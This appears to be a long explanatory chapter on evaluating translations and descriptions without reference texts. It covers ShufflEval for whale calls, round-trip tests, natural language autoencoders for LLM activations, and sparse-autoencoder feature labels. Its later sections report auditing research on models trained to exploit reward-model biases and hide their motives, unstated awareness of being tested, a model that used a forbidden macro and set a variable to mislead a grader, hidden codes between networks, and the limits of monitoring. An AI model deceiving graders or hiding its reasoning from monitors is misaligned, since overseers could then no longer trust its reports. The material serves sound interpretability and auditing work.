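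Hallucinated translations differ in how far they depart from the source. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on translation from Sinhala, calls them fully detached if they have no connection with the source, and strongly detached if they keep the topic but invent the facts. Smaller inventions are harder to find. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) cite an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" whose Dutch translation attributed the program to North Korea, although the English sentence named no country.

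Developers usually look for such errors with reference-free quality estimation, in which a judge compares the translation with the source. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested this on English translations of Buddhist texts in Pali. Three strong language models scored a sample of 3,000 translations, and the 10% they scored worst contained 81.6% of the major errors. That figure is probably too high, because the same models had also labeled the errors, with a human translation to consult. But when Metzger, who has studied Pali, labeled 500 translations himself, the models' scores were still the best of the signals tested. Judges no stronger than the translators did clearly worse, and a program built for quality estimation did little better than chance in a small trial.

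The judge therefore has to know the source language well. *M-GATE* (2026) points out that model judges are least reliable in languages with little text. For whale calls, there is no competent judge. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, argue that a judge can assess fluency from the output alone but needs the source to assess whether a translation preserves the meaning. ShufflEval is an attempt to learn something about the meaning when the judge can't read the source.

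### Shuffling the turns

Take the whale dialogue that Paradise and colleagues invented. The calf proposes a dive, its mother objects that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, the calf says it was fifty, and she agrees to go after ten more. To run ShufflEval, a researcher splits the recording into these four turns, and the translator translates each one without seeing the others. She then rearranges the English turns, perhaps putting "It was fifty breaths" first, and asks a language model which of the two orders reads more naturally. She repeats this with other arrangements and averages the answers. The formula is

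loss(T) = [1 / (k! − 1)] × Σ ρ(T, T_π)

T is the translation in its original order, k is the number of turns, and T_π is the same turns in another order, π. The sum runs over every order except the original. The judge's answer, ρ, is 1 if it picks the shuffled version and 0 if it picks the original. Four turns have 24 possible orders, so there are 23 comparisons. If the judge picks the shuffled version in three of them, the loss is 3/23, or 0.13. The ShufflEval score is one minus the loss, which is 0.87 here. Random guessing would give about 0.5.

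Even six turns can be put in 719 wrong orders, so Paradise and colleagues used ten random ones for each translation. They gave the judge each comparison twice, swapping which version came first, because some models tend to choose the first one. They excluded one model that chose by position 99.9% of the time.

Translating the turns separately is essential because a translator that saw the whole conversation could ignore it and make up a coherent one, and the judge would easily recognize the right order. If the translator has to invent each turn in isolation, its third turn can't answer its second, because it has no access to the second. This happened when Paradise and colleagues had the models translate the Santali article one paragraph at a time. GPT-3.5 began with forest fires, moved on to a revolt against the British, and ended with fables about a thirsty crow and a tiger. GPT-4 went from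 a famine in Lanka to the International Day of the Disappeared and then to the history of dreams. But GPT-5 kept to the railway in all six paragraphs.

However, a translator that can't see the context also makes mistakes it might otherwise avoid. When GPT-5 translated the article one paragraph at a time, it wrote that a railway minister had two new roads built because of a political movement near the border. When it translated the whole article at once, it wrote that he had the railway line renewed, which agrees with the English Wikipedia article.

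Computer scientists have used shuffled texts since the 2000s to test programs that measure coherence. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) reports that a model trained to recognize the original order of newspaper articles picked it 97.8% of the time, but suggests that the model may have learned to spot traces of shuffling instead of judging coherence. The paper recommends using models without such training, and ShufflEval uses models of this kind.

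Ordinary quality scores are a poor substitute for this comparison. *MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) tested eight scoring methods on French, Spanish and German translations with some sentences moved out of order. Nearly all the methods detected the change when they scored one sentence at a time, because a moved sentence no longer matched the original beside it. They did worse when they scored longer passages, where they had to detect that the text no longer flowed.

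### Trials on languages with known translations

Paradise and colleagues first tested possible judges on genuine English. They took the first six paragraphs of each of 100 Wikipedia articles and asked each model to tell the original order from a shuffled one. GPT-3.5 was right 61% of the time and GPT-5 96%, so they chose GPT-5. The judge's accuracy limits how high a good translator can score. With GPT-3.5, even a perfect translation would probably score only about 0.61, not far above guessing.

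They then had fifteen models translate ten articles from each of ten Wikipedias in languages with little text. For every translation they calculated a ShufflEval score and a conventional score, for which GPT-4 compared the translation with the English article on the same subject. Across the 1,500 combinations of article and translator, the two scores had a correlation of 0.54, so ShufflEval is only a rough guide to the quality of a single translation. The correlation was much higher when they averaged the scores for each translator or each language:

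| Scores averaged by | Wikipedia articles | Constructed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Averaging removes much of the noise, which came partly from using only ten shuffles and partly from English articles that were not direct translations. The wide range of translators, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, probably also raised the correlation. Even a test that could only separate weak models from strong ones would produce a high correlation across that range. Distinguishing between several poor whale translators might be much harder.

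GPT-5 invented the constructed languages, which Paradise and colleagues wanted to be as unlike human language as possible. Quol's speakers communicate by rearranging organs that orbit their bodies. Tuliq's speakers talk through hundreds of kilometers of rock using neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. The translators worked sentence by sentence on these languages, and GPT-5 recognized the original order of the English reference texts 94% of the time.

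These languages are less like whale communication than they sound, because the translators did not have to decipher them. Each prompt included a description of the speakers' culture and language, 67,000 to 88,000 characters long, with a grammar and a vocabulary. Paradise and colleagues left out two models because they could not process that much text. GPT-5 also wrote the texts and their reference translations, was one of the translators, and was the judge. It may have followed its own inventions more easily than another model would. A preference for its own style should matter less, since both versions in each comparison contain the same sentences.

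The experiments show that ShufflEval can rank translators that have some knowledge of a language. For a language nobody can read, a researcher would have to assume that the relation between the two scores still holds, as developers do when they use substitute scores for unpaired texts.

### Good translations that fail and bad ones that pass

Even a perfect translator may score no better than chance if the signals are simple. In the invented cow conversation from the first section, four of the five turns are identical and the other is "I'm hungry." Reordering them produces only five different texts, and none makes noticeably more sense than the others. A score near 0.5 could therefore mean that the translator is bad or that the signals are too simple for their order to matter.

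A bad translation can also get a high score. Paradise and colleagues describe a conversation in which every turn begins with a number, one higher than the last. A translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly. They expect anyone who read the output to notice, and in this case they are surely right.

Other shortcuts would be harder to notice. Suppose whales usually open an exchange with one call and close it with another. A translator that rendered these as "Good morning" and "Good night" would score well whatever the calls meant. A translator could also exploit rubato, the gradual change in the duration of codas, by translating long codas as remarks about setting out on a journey and short ones as remarks about arriving, so that the result read like a story. Paradise and colleagues suggest that developers might use ShufflEval to train translators as well as to judge them.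 Training would favor any shortcut that raised the score, and the shortcut would work just as well on held-out recordings.

Pure hallucination ignores the source, so it should not score above 0.5 on average. These translators respond to a real pattern in the recordings but supply its meaning themselves, which makes the result a projection.

One possible negative control is to assign the same English sentences to the calls at random, many times, and run ShufflEval on each version. If some random assignments score as high as the proposed translation, its score probably comes mostly from the order of the calls. Scrambling the recordings would be less informative because, as with the Indus seals, it removes the order that any translator could exploit.

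Order in the sounds does not show how much the meanings depend on one another. *Structure Across Voices* (2026) sorted recorded sounds into groups and measured how much more predictable their sequence was than a shuffled one. The difference was 0.698 bits per sound for finches, 0.136 for whales, 0.117 for marmosets and 0.065 for humans. The human recordings had the smallest difference, even though the meanings of people's remarks depend on one another.

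A translation can also be wrong throughout and still make sense in order. For example, a translator might consistently replace dives with meals and breaths with songs. The calf then asks to eat soon, its mother says they finished eating only ten songs ago, the calf says it was fifty, and she agrees to eat after ten more. The judge could recognize the order as easily as before. This is the same kind of error as swapping "left" and "right", which Goldwasser and colleagues had already identified as a problem for their theory.

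With more text, the wrong mapping might produce strange sentences, such as one about eating to a depth of 800 meters. A prior could catch this, but ShufflEval might not, because the sentence is equally strange however the text is shuffled. Paradise and colleagues make a similar point about text in alternating capital and small letters, which is unpleasant to read but no worse when shuffled. For this reason, they recommend combining ShufflEval with other scores.

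Small errors of meaning can escape both kinds of check. Gain and colleagues discuss the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. A translation that made it Mohan's would add information, but it would be plausible and would probably fit the surrounding text. Their argument applies to ShufflEval, though they don't discuss it, because its judge never sees the source. The Dutch sentence about North Korea could pass in the same way.

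### Recordings instead of experiments

Paradise and colleagues also argue that at this stage researchers could learn to translate almost as well from recordings as from playback experiments, at lower cost and without disturbing the animals. They imagine two teams choosing from the same large family of translators. One team runs n experiments and finds the best translator in the family. The other only collects recordings, and picks the translator with the lowest average loss on them. The loss can be ShufflEval's or another measure between 0 and 1, including one that checks translations against observations such as the animals' location. With at least 99% probability,

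loss from recordings ≤ loss from experiments + √[ εc × (3b/2 + 10/n) ]

Here ε is the cost of one recording divided by the cost of one experiment, c is how many times smaller the second team's budget is, and b is the number of bits needed to specify a translator divided by the number of experiments. If every experiment rules out half the remaining translators, b is 1.

Suppose the first team runs 100 experiments, a recording costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, and the second team has a quarter of the money. The second team can afford 60,000 recordings, and its loss will be at most about 0.05 higher than the first team's. Paradise and colleagues consider this difference small enough to accept while even rough translation is not yet possible. But the result depends heavily on the cost ratio, which is only an illustration. If a recording cost 1/100 as much as an experiment, the upper limit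 on the difference would rise to about 0.25.

They consider one bit per experiment generous to the first team because real experiments are noisy. But some experiments could yield more. For example, the direction of a honeybee's flight can rule out far more than half the candidates. At four bits per experiment, the gap in the first example would double to about 0.10.

The analysis also assumes that the recordings are independent samples and that the second team can find the translator with the lowest loss. Paradise and colleagues acknowledge that no computer could carry out this search in practice. They list four exceptions in which experiments may be especially useful, including computational difficulty and fine distinctions. To illustrate fine distinctions, they describe a learner who wants to find the temperature at which people start calling the weather warm. If she can choose which temperatures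 to ask about, each answer halves the remaining range, and ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold. With randomly chosen temperatures, she would need roughly a thousand answers to do as well.

The other two exceptions are counterfactuals, meaning what would happen under different circumstances, and content unlike anything in the recordings. These could matter a great deal for meaning. The bound compares the two teams only by their loss, and if the loss is ShufflEval's, a translator that confuses dives with meals may do as well as the correct one. Recordings that include the whales' depth could help, since a call for a dive should come before dives, but they would not show whether the call made the other whales dive. To find out, researchers would have to play the call when nothing else was prompting a dive, as in the vervet experiments.

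## Translating a model's internal activity into words and back

ShufflEval's judge isn't given the source, so a translation can be wrong throughout and still pass. If the translation is put back into the original language, the researcher can compare the result with the source, without a reference translation or a speaker of the language. Developers already use such round trips to train translation systems on unpaired text, and AI researchers now use them to score descriptions of a model's activations.

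### Why a perfect round trip proves little

Suppose a language has only two words, *zib* ("hot") and *tor* ("cold"). A translator mixes them up and translates *zib* as "cold". She makes the same mistake when translating back, so "cold" becomes *zib* again, and every text comes back unchanged even though every translation is wrong.

This works for a language of any size. Let f be the right translator, which gives every source text x its own English text f(x), and let p be any reshuffling of those English texts. A wrong translator, g, applies f and then p:

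g(x) = p(f(x))

The return journey undoes p and then undoes f:

f⁻¹(p⁻¹(g(x))) = f⁻¹(p⁻¹(p(f(x)))) = f⁻¹(f(x)) = x

A round trip returns the original text whatever reshuffling p is. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten source texts with ten English ones, and all of them pass this test, although only one is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues' translator that swaps "left" and "right" is an example of such a reshuffling. Their theory required false translations to sound plausible, but a round trip does not.

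A round trip can detect lost information. If a translator turns two different source texts into the same English sentence, no reverse translator can restore both. But a correct translation may also lose information. French *tu* and *vous* both become "you" in English, so a correctly translated *tu* may come back as *vous*.

The test is much stronger if the person translating back learned the language separately. She would turn "cold" into *tor*, and the mistake would be obvious. A mistake can go unnoticed if both directions share it, which is likely when one person compiles both dictionaries or developers train two networks together. For an unknown language, nobody can supply an independent reverse translation.

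Two networks can also pass information in a form that people don't notice. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Casey Chu and colleagues examined a system trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and then recover the original photographs from the maps. Street maps leave out details such as skylights, yet the recovered photographs had them in the right places. The first network had stored them in the map as color variations too faint to see, and adding a little noise spoiled the recovery. Chu and colleagues could also add a faint pattern to a map that made the system produce an unrelated photograph of their choice. The maps looked reasonable, but the round trip succeeded because of information that a person wouldn't see in them.

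### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, applied the round trip to activations in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it to a more restricted form. In their autoencoder, that form is a short English text.

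A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, reads one layer of one target model. It takes the activation h at a single word or piece of a word and processes it in two steps:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder, and the researchers put h there instead of a word's embedding. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text, z.
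2. The reconstructor, another copy of the target model, stops at the layer that h came from. It reads z without seeing h, and a final calculation converts its own last activation into an estimate, ĥ.

Training tries to make this error as small as possible, averaged over many activations:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It generates descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a good reconstruction.

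The raw error is hard to interpret because activations from the same model resemble one another, so even a poor guess may come fairly close. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. A score of 0 means the descriptions were no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The evaluated NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

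This objective doesn't require z to be readable or related to the meaning of h. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so they gave both networks a warm start. They showed pieces of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these answers from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the answers. This alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it had learned.

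The descriptions therefore start as one model's guesses about another, based only on the text. The warm start makes them readable, but it probably also introduces projection.

### How the developers tested it

According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on three Claude models, using five tasks where they could tell in advance what an activation should contain. Results improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%. These tasks show that the descriptions contain relevant information, but not that a natural language autoencoder is the only way to get it, since any language model that could read the original text would probably do well on them.

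The researchers also looked for hidden codes like the one in the street maps. They had good reason to, since some early runs without the warm start had ended in garbled text while the score went up. If the verbalizer stored information in its exact wording or in the order of its snippets, rewriting the description should destroy that information. They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the score fell only a little each time.

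However, these rewrites would probably miss a code that swaps "hot" and "cold". A reconstructor that had learned to read "cold" as "hot" might well read the French *froid* ("cold") as "hot" too.

Many statements in the descriptions were false. For example, an NLA's description for a passage about Korean historical records included a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Such errors were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions for neighboring words. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the reconstruction score is not a reliable test of whether a particular claim is true.

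Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could find these errors because they had the text. Claims about what the model was doing with the text are harder to check, so they tested some of these claims by intervening on the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead, but the method worked only about half the time.

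Adding anything to do with mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, which would also explain that result. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and adjusted the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random adjustment. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it could not have promoted them directly. However, the behavior changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

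### Clues for auditors

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that the model's training data had paired English translations of prompts with answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. This is good evidence for the NLA's descriptions, because the faulty data existed whether or not the descriptions were right.

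In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this explanation.

Confirming whether a model recognizes that it is taking a test is harder. Auditors care because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to a test. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model had never written that it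 suspected a test. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, and pushing the activations toward or away from "testing" moved the rate in the expected direction.

The researchers concluded that NLAs can detect a model's unstated awareness that it is being tested. They warn that a rate of 20% does not mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. In a blackmail evaluation, the NLA flagged fewer responses than could be identified from the model's own written remarks, probably because the 50 random points often missed the relevant passage.

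### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can help rebuild an activation without explaining what the activation does. In their example, an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might list those words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can find the right activation from those words alone, deleting the explanation, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction score.

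They also compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from a question about Dallas to the answer "Austin". A reconstructor that needed only "Texas" would score both phrases equally.

This problem can arise even if the verbalizer and reconstructor share no code. An explanation can be wrong because the reconstruction doesn't depend on it.

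In the experiment with "reward" and "penalty", changing a word in the explanation changed the reconstruction and then the model's behavior. Šekrst and Geld argue that this doesn't answer the objection, because the evidence came from the behavior and not from the score. The result also leaves open whether the activation represents a belief about rewards, an instruction, or a tendency to choose certain numbers. They make a similar point about test awareness. An activation that responded to artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark's format could produce the same results even if the model had no belief about being tested.

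Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that such checking is hardest in the cases that matter most, such as hidden goals and deception. For example, in Anthropic's work on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and set a variable indicating that it had not. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The transcript shows that the model used a macro and set the variable, but not why.

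Šekrst and Geld propose separating the parts of an NLA's description that identify an activation from the parts that explain it, and testing a sample of the explanations with interventions. They also propose publishing the error rate for claims that people can check and treating it as the minimum error rate for claims that people can't check. Their argument is philosophical, with no new experiments, so it shows what the score doesn't guarantee but not how often the descriptions are misleading.

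### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter to the score. The method is to replace one specific claim with a false alternative, for example by changing "lentil soup" to "tomato soup", leave everything else alone, and run the reconstructor again:

dependence on a claim = score of the original description − score with that claim changed

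Here a score of 0 is the typical match with an activation from some other text, and 1 is a perfect match. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen amount.

Dingeto tested an NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. Its descriptions scored well, at 0.84. But changing a specific claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims, and by more than 0.02 for only 4.2%. Paraphrasing a description made little difference, while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The general subject of the text therefore seems to account for most of the score.

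A claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction, so this does not mean that 98% of the claims were false. The test also misses some claims that do matter. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, it recovered the topic only 28% of the time. Much of the detail may also not have been in the activations. Probes, simple programs trained to read particular information from activations, recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. These results support the developers' advice to read NLAs for themes, but a good score is very weak evidence that a particular name or number is correct.

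In a second experiment, Dingeto generated stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so that the correct description of every activation was known. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five ordinary training runs. A private code is a false statement that the reconstruction depends on. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever a story contained a lantern, and the reconstructor would learn to decode "mirror" as "lantern". This is the same reshuffling as in the proof, and it arose without being built in.

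Dingeto exposed the codes by substituting a separately trained reconstructor, which had not learned to read "mirror" as "lantern". The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained useful. Such a reconstructor gives NLAs something like the independent reverse translator that an unknown language lacks. However, the codes appeared in small artificial cases, and Dingeto attributes the weak results for Qwen to missing detail rather than to codes.

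Many wrong descriptions can reconstruct an activation well, so which ones an NLA uses may depend largely on its warm start. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which some NLAs started from plausible descriptions and others from implausible ones, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. Reinforcement learning raised the share of plausible descriptions only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the NLAs with an implausible start, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% in those with a plausible start. If larger models behave the same way, a good reconstruction score cannot show that training has corrected a bad start.

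Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward went up, but a separate audit found no improvement. The proposed remedy, RECAP, instead trains the target model to keep chosen facts easy for extra predictors to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

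The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small language model. New verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. But a separately trained probe that checked their claims scored true ones above false ones about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then had a program edit false descriptions to improve their reconstruction scores. The edits removed about 87% of the scoring penalty for false descriptions, but the probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time. Without RECAP, it did so 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

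RECAP can therefore check facts about topics the developer chose in advance, but it would be of little use for finding a motive that nobody thought to look for. The developer would also have to train the target model differently to use RECAP at all.

### The verbalizer's own knowledge

Researchers can create ground truth by planting something in a model and checking whether an NLA finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why it did so.

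AI agents investigated this model with various tools. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause of its behavior without access to its training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study.

However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the study. Its references to the study could have come from that training instead of the activation. One result suggests that the activation mattered. Text from NLAs that read a later layer often mentioned particular biases but did not mention reward models. If the verbalizer had only been repeating what it had learned, the choice of layer should have made less difference.

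Li and colleagues had raised this problem for earlier verbalizers in September 2025, in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* They first showed that a language model given the original text and no activations could succeed on the usual tests, so success did not show that a verbalizer had learned anything from inside the target model. They then trained target models on facts about invented people, which the verbalizers had never seen. The verbalizers' answers often reflected information from their own training rather than what the target had learned. These experiments came before NLAs and can't settle how well NLAs work, but they suggest a useful control: teaching the target facts that are kept from the verbalizer.

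### Finding a secret word

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that meets this condition. The test used the NLAs released for four open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and 20 altered versions of each model that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word such as "moon" or "salt". The NLAs came from the original models, so they had not learned the secret words.

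The team gave an altered model and its original the same neutral prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and had the verbalizer describe the difference. A verbalizer learns from whole activations rather than differences, so they first tested it on analogies such as king − man + woman, where the expected answer is "queen". At the best position, between 80% and 87% of descriptions named the expected answer, and they hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word.

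The NLAs found the secret word for most of the altered models. The team took four descriptions at each position and counted a success if any of them contained the word. Success rates were highest at positions before the user's prompt, where an activation depends only on the fixed opening text and the model itself. Within the prompt, they were mostly below 30%.

As a control, the team checked how often each secret word appeared in descriptions of the other altered models. Most words were much more common in descriptions of the model that concealed them. But "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" came up for nearly all the models, so finding "book" in descriptions of the model that concealed it proves little.

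They then trained two of the NLAs further on differences between models, using six of the secrets, and tested them on seven others. For Qwen, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the shares for wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2%, so the verbalizer had not just learned to list more nouns. For the smaller Gemma model, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, mainly for words it had already found occasionally.

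A secret word is an easy target for several reasons. The team knew the answers and could search the descriptions for them, whereas an auditor would have to pick the right word out of everything the verbalizer wrote. The team also had the original model to subtract, and the altered versions had received only light additional training. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been retrained on more than five trillion words and word pieces, mostly code, differed so much from the original that the NLA no longer worked on it.

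Broad habits were harder to find than single words. The team tried three versions of Qwen trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, which tends to make a model misbehave in other ways too. An AI agent read the NLA's descriptions and guessed what the training had done, and a grader scored its guesses from 1 to 5. They averaged 2.67, better than the 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. But activation oracles, which are verbalizers trained to answer questions, averaged 3.18, and a method that needs no trained verbalizer averaged 3.55. The NLA's descriptions typically began with the style and format of a text, such as a blog post, and mentioned the subject of the harmful advice only in passing, so the agent mistook the style for the main finding. The team attributes this emphasis on style to the way NLAs learn to write descriptions.

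### From investigation to monitoring

An NLA writes about 500 tokens (words or word pieces) for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to run one on every part of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which passages to examine.

Demand for such tools has still grown. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but by December 3 had moved much of its effort to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of its misbehavior. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written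 steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic now runs production monitors that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

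## Testing labels for a model's internal features

A verbalizer describes a whole activation in a few sentences. Many researchers instead split the activation into features and give each feature a short label, such as "sharks" or "legal citations". Each label is a proposed meaning, and it can be wrong in the same ways as an entry in a decipherer's dictionary. Unlike a decipherer, the researcher can test the label on any amount of new text and change the feature to see what happens.

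### Splitting an activation into features

Many of a network's individual units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron is often a poor candidate for a feature. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network uses more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

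A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to recover these directions. It converts an activation x into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, z₁ is how active that feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the network to minimize

loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m) ]

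The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most of the z values to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the second term and keep a fixed number of the most active features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) split activations of 2,304 numbers each from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, into 73,728 features. Between 80 and 320 of these features were active at a time, depending on the setting.

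The preference for few active features is an assumption, and it can lead training to choose the wrong ones. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the directions are (1, 0) for sharks, (0, 1) for boats and (0.6, 0.8) for diving. The activation (3, 4) exactly equals 3 parts sharks plus 4 parts boats, or 5 parts diving. The total activity is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favors diving, even if the text was about a shark beside a boat. Training can also fail to separate features that always occur together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

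### Predicting where a feature is active

The autoencoder finds directions but does not name them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), showed how to name a model's internal features automatically, using single neurons. GPT-4 read texts with the neuron's activation marked at each word and wrote a short explanation. A model then used only the explanation and a text to predict how active the neuron would be at each word. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, released an explanation and a score for every neuron in GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's.

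Guessing an activation for every word takes a lot of computation, so researchers now mostly use simpler tests. In detection, a language model is given the label and a set of texts, and picks out the texts in which the feature should be active. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the words that activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used a form of detection in which GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 texts where the feature was most active. A second copy then sorted 100 texts by whether they activated the feature, which half of them did, and was right 90% of the time on average for one common type of autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), an earlier study of a different model, reported an average detection score of 0.72, with a quarter of the labels below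 0.62.

A label can fit all the strongest examples because it is too broad. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature whose top three texts contain "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. The feature responds to the letters "lat", but its automatic label was "common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Detection should reveal that this label is too broad, because nearly every text contains a noun, including texts that don't activate the feature.

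A moderately broad label is more likely to pass. Suppose a feature responds only to sharks, but its label is "animals". In 1,000 ordinary sentences, 5 mention sharks and another 45 mention other animals. Someone using the label to predict which sentences activate the feature would choose 50 and be wrong about 45 of them. But in a test with 50 shark sentences and 50 random others, the same person would get only two or three wrong, for a score of about 98%. A harder test would include sentences about dolphins and tigers, where "animals" and "sharks" give different predictions.

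A label can also be too narrow when the examples come from only one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as a German bomber being rammed in 1940. In novels, the top sentences described people taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the other two.

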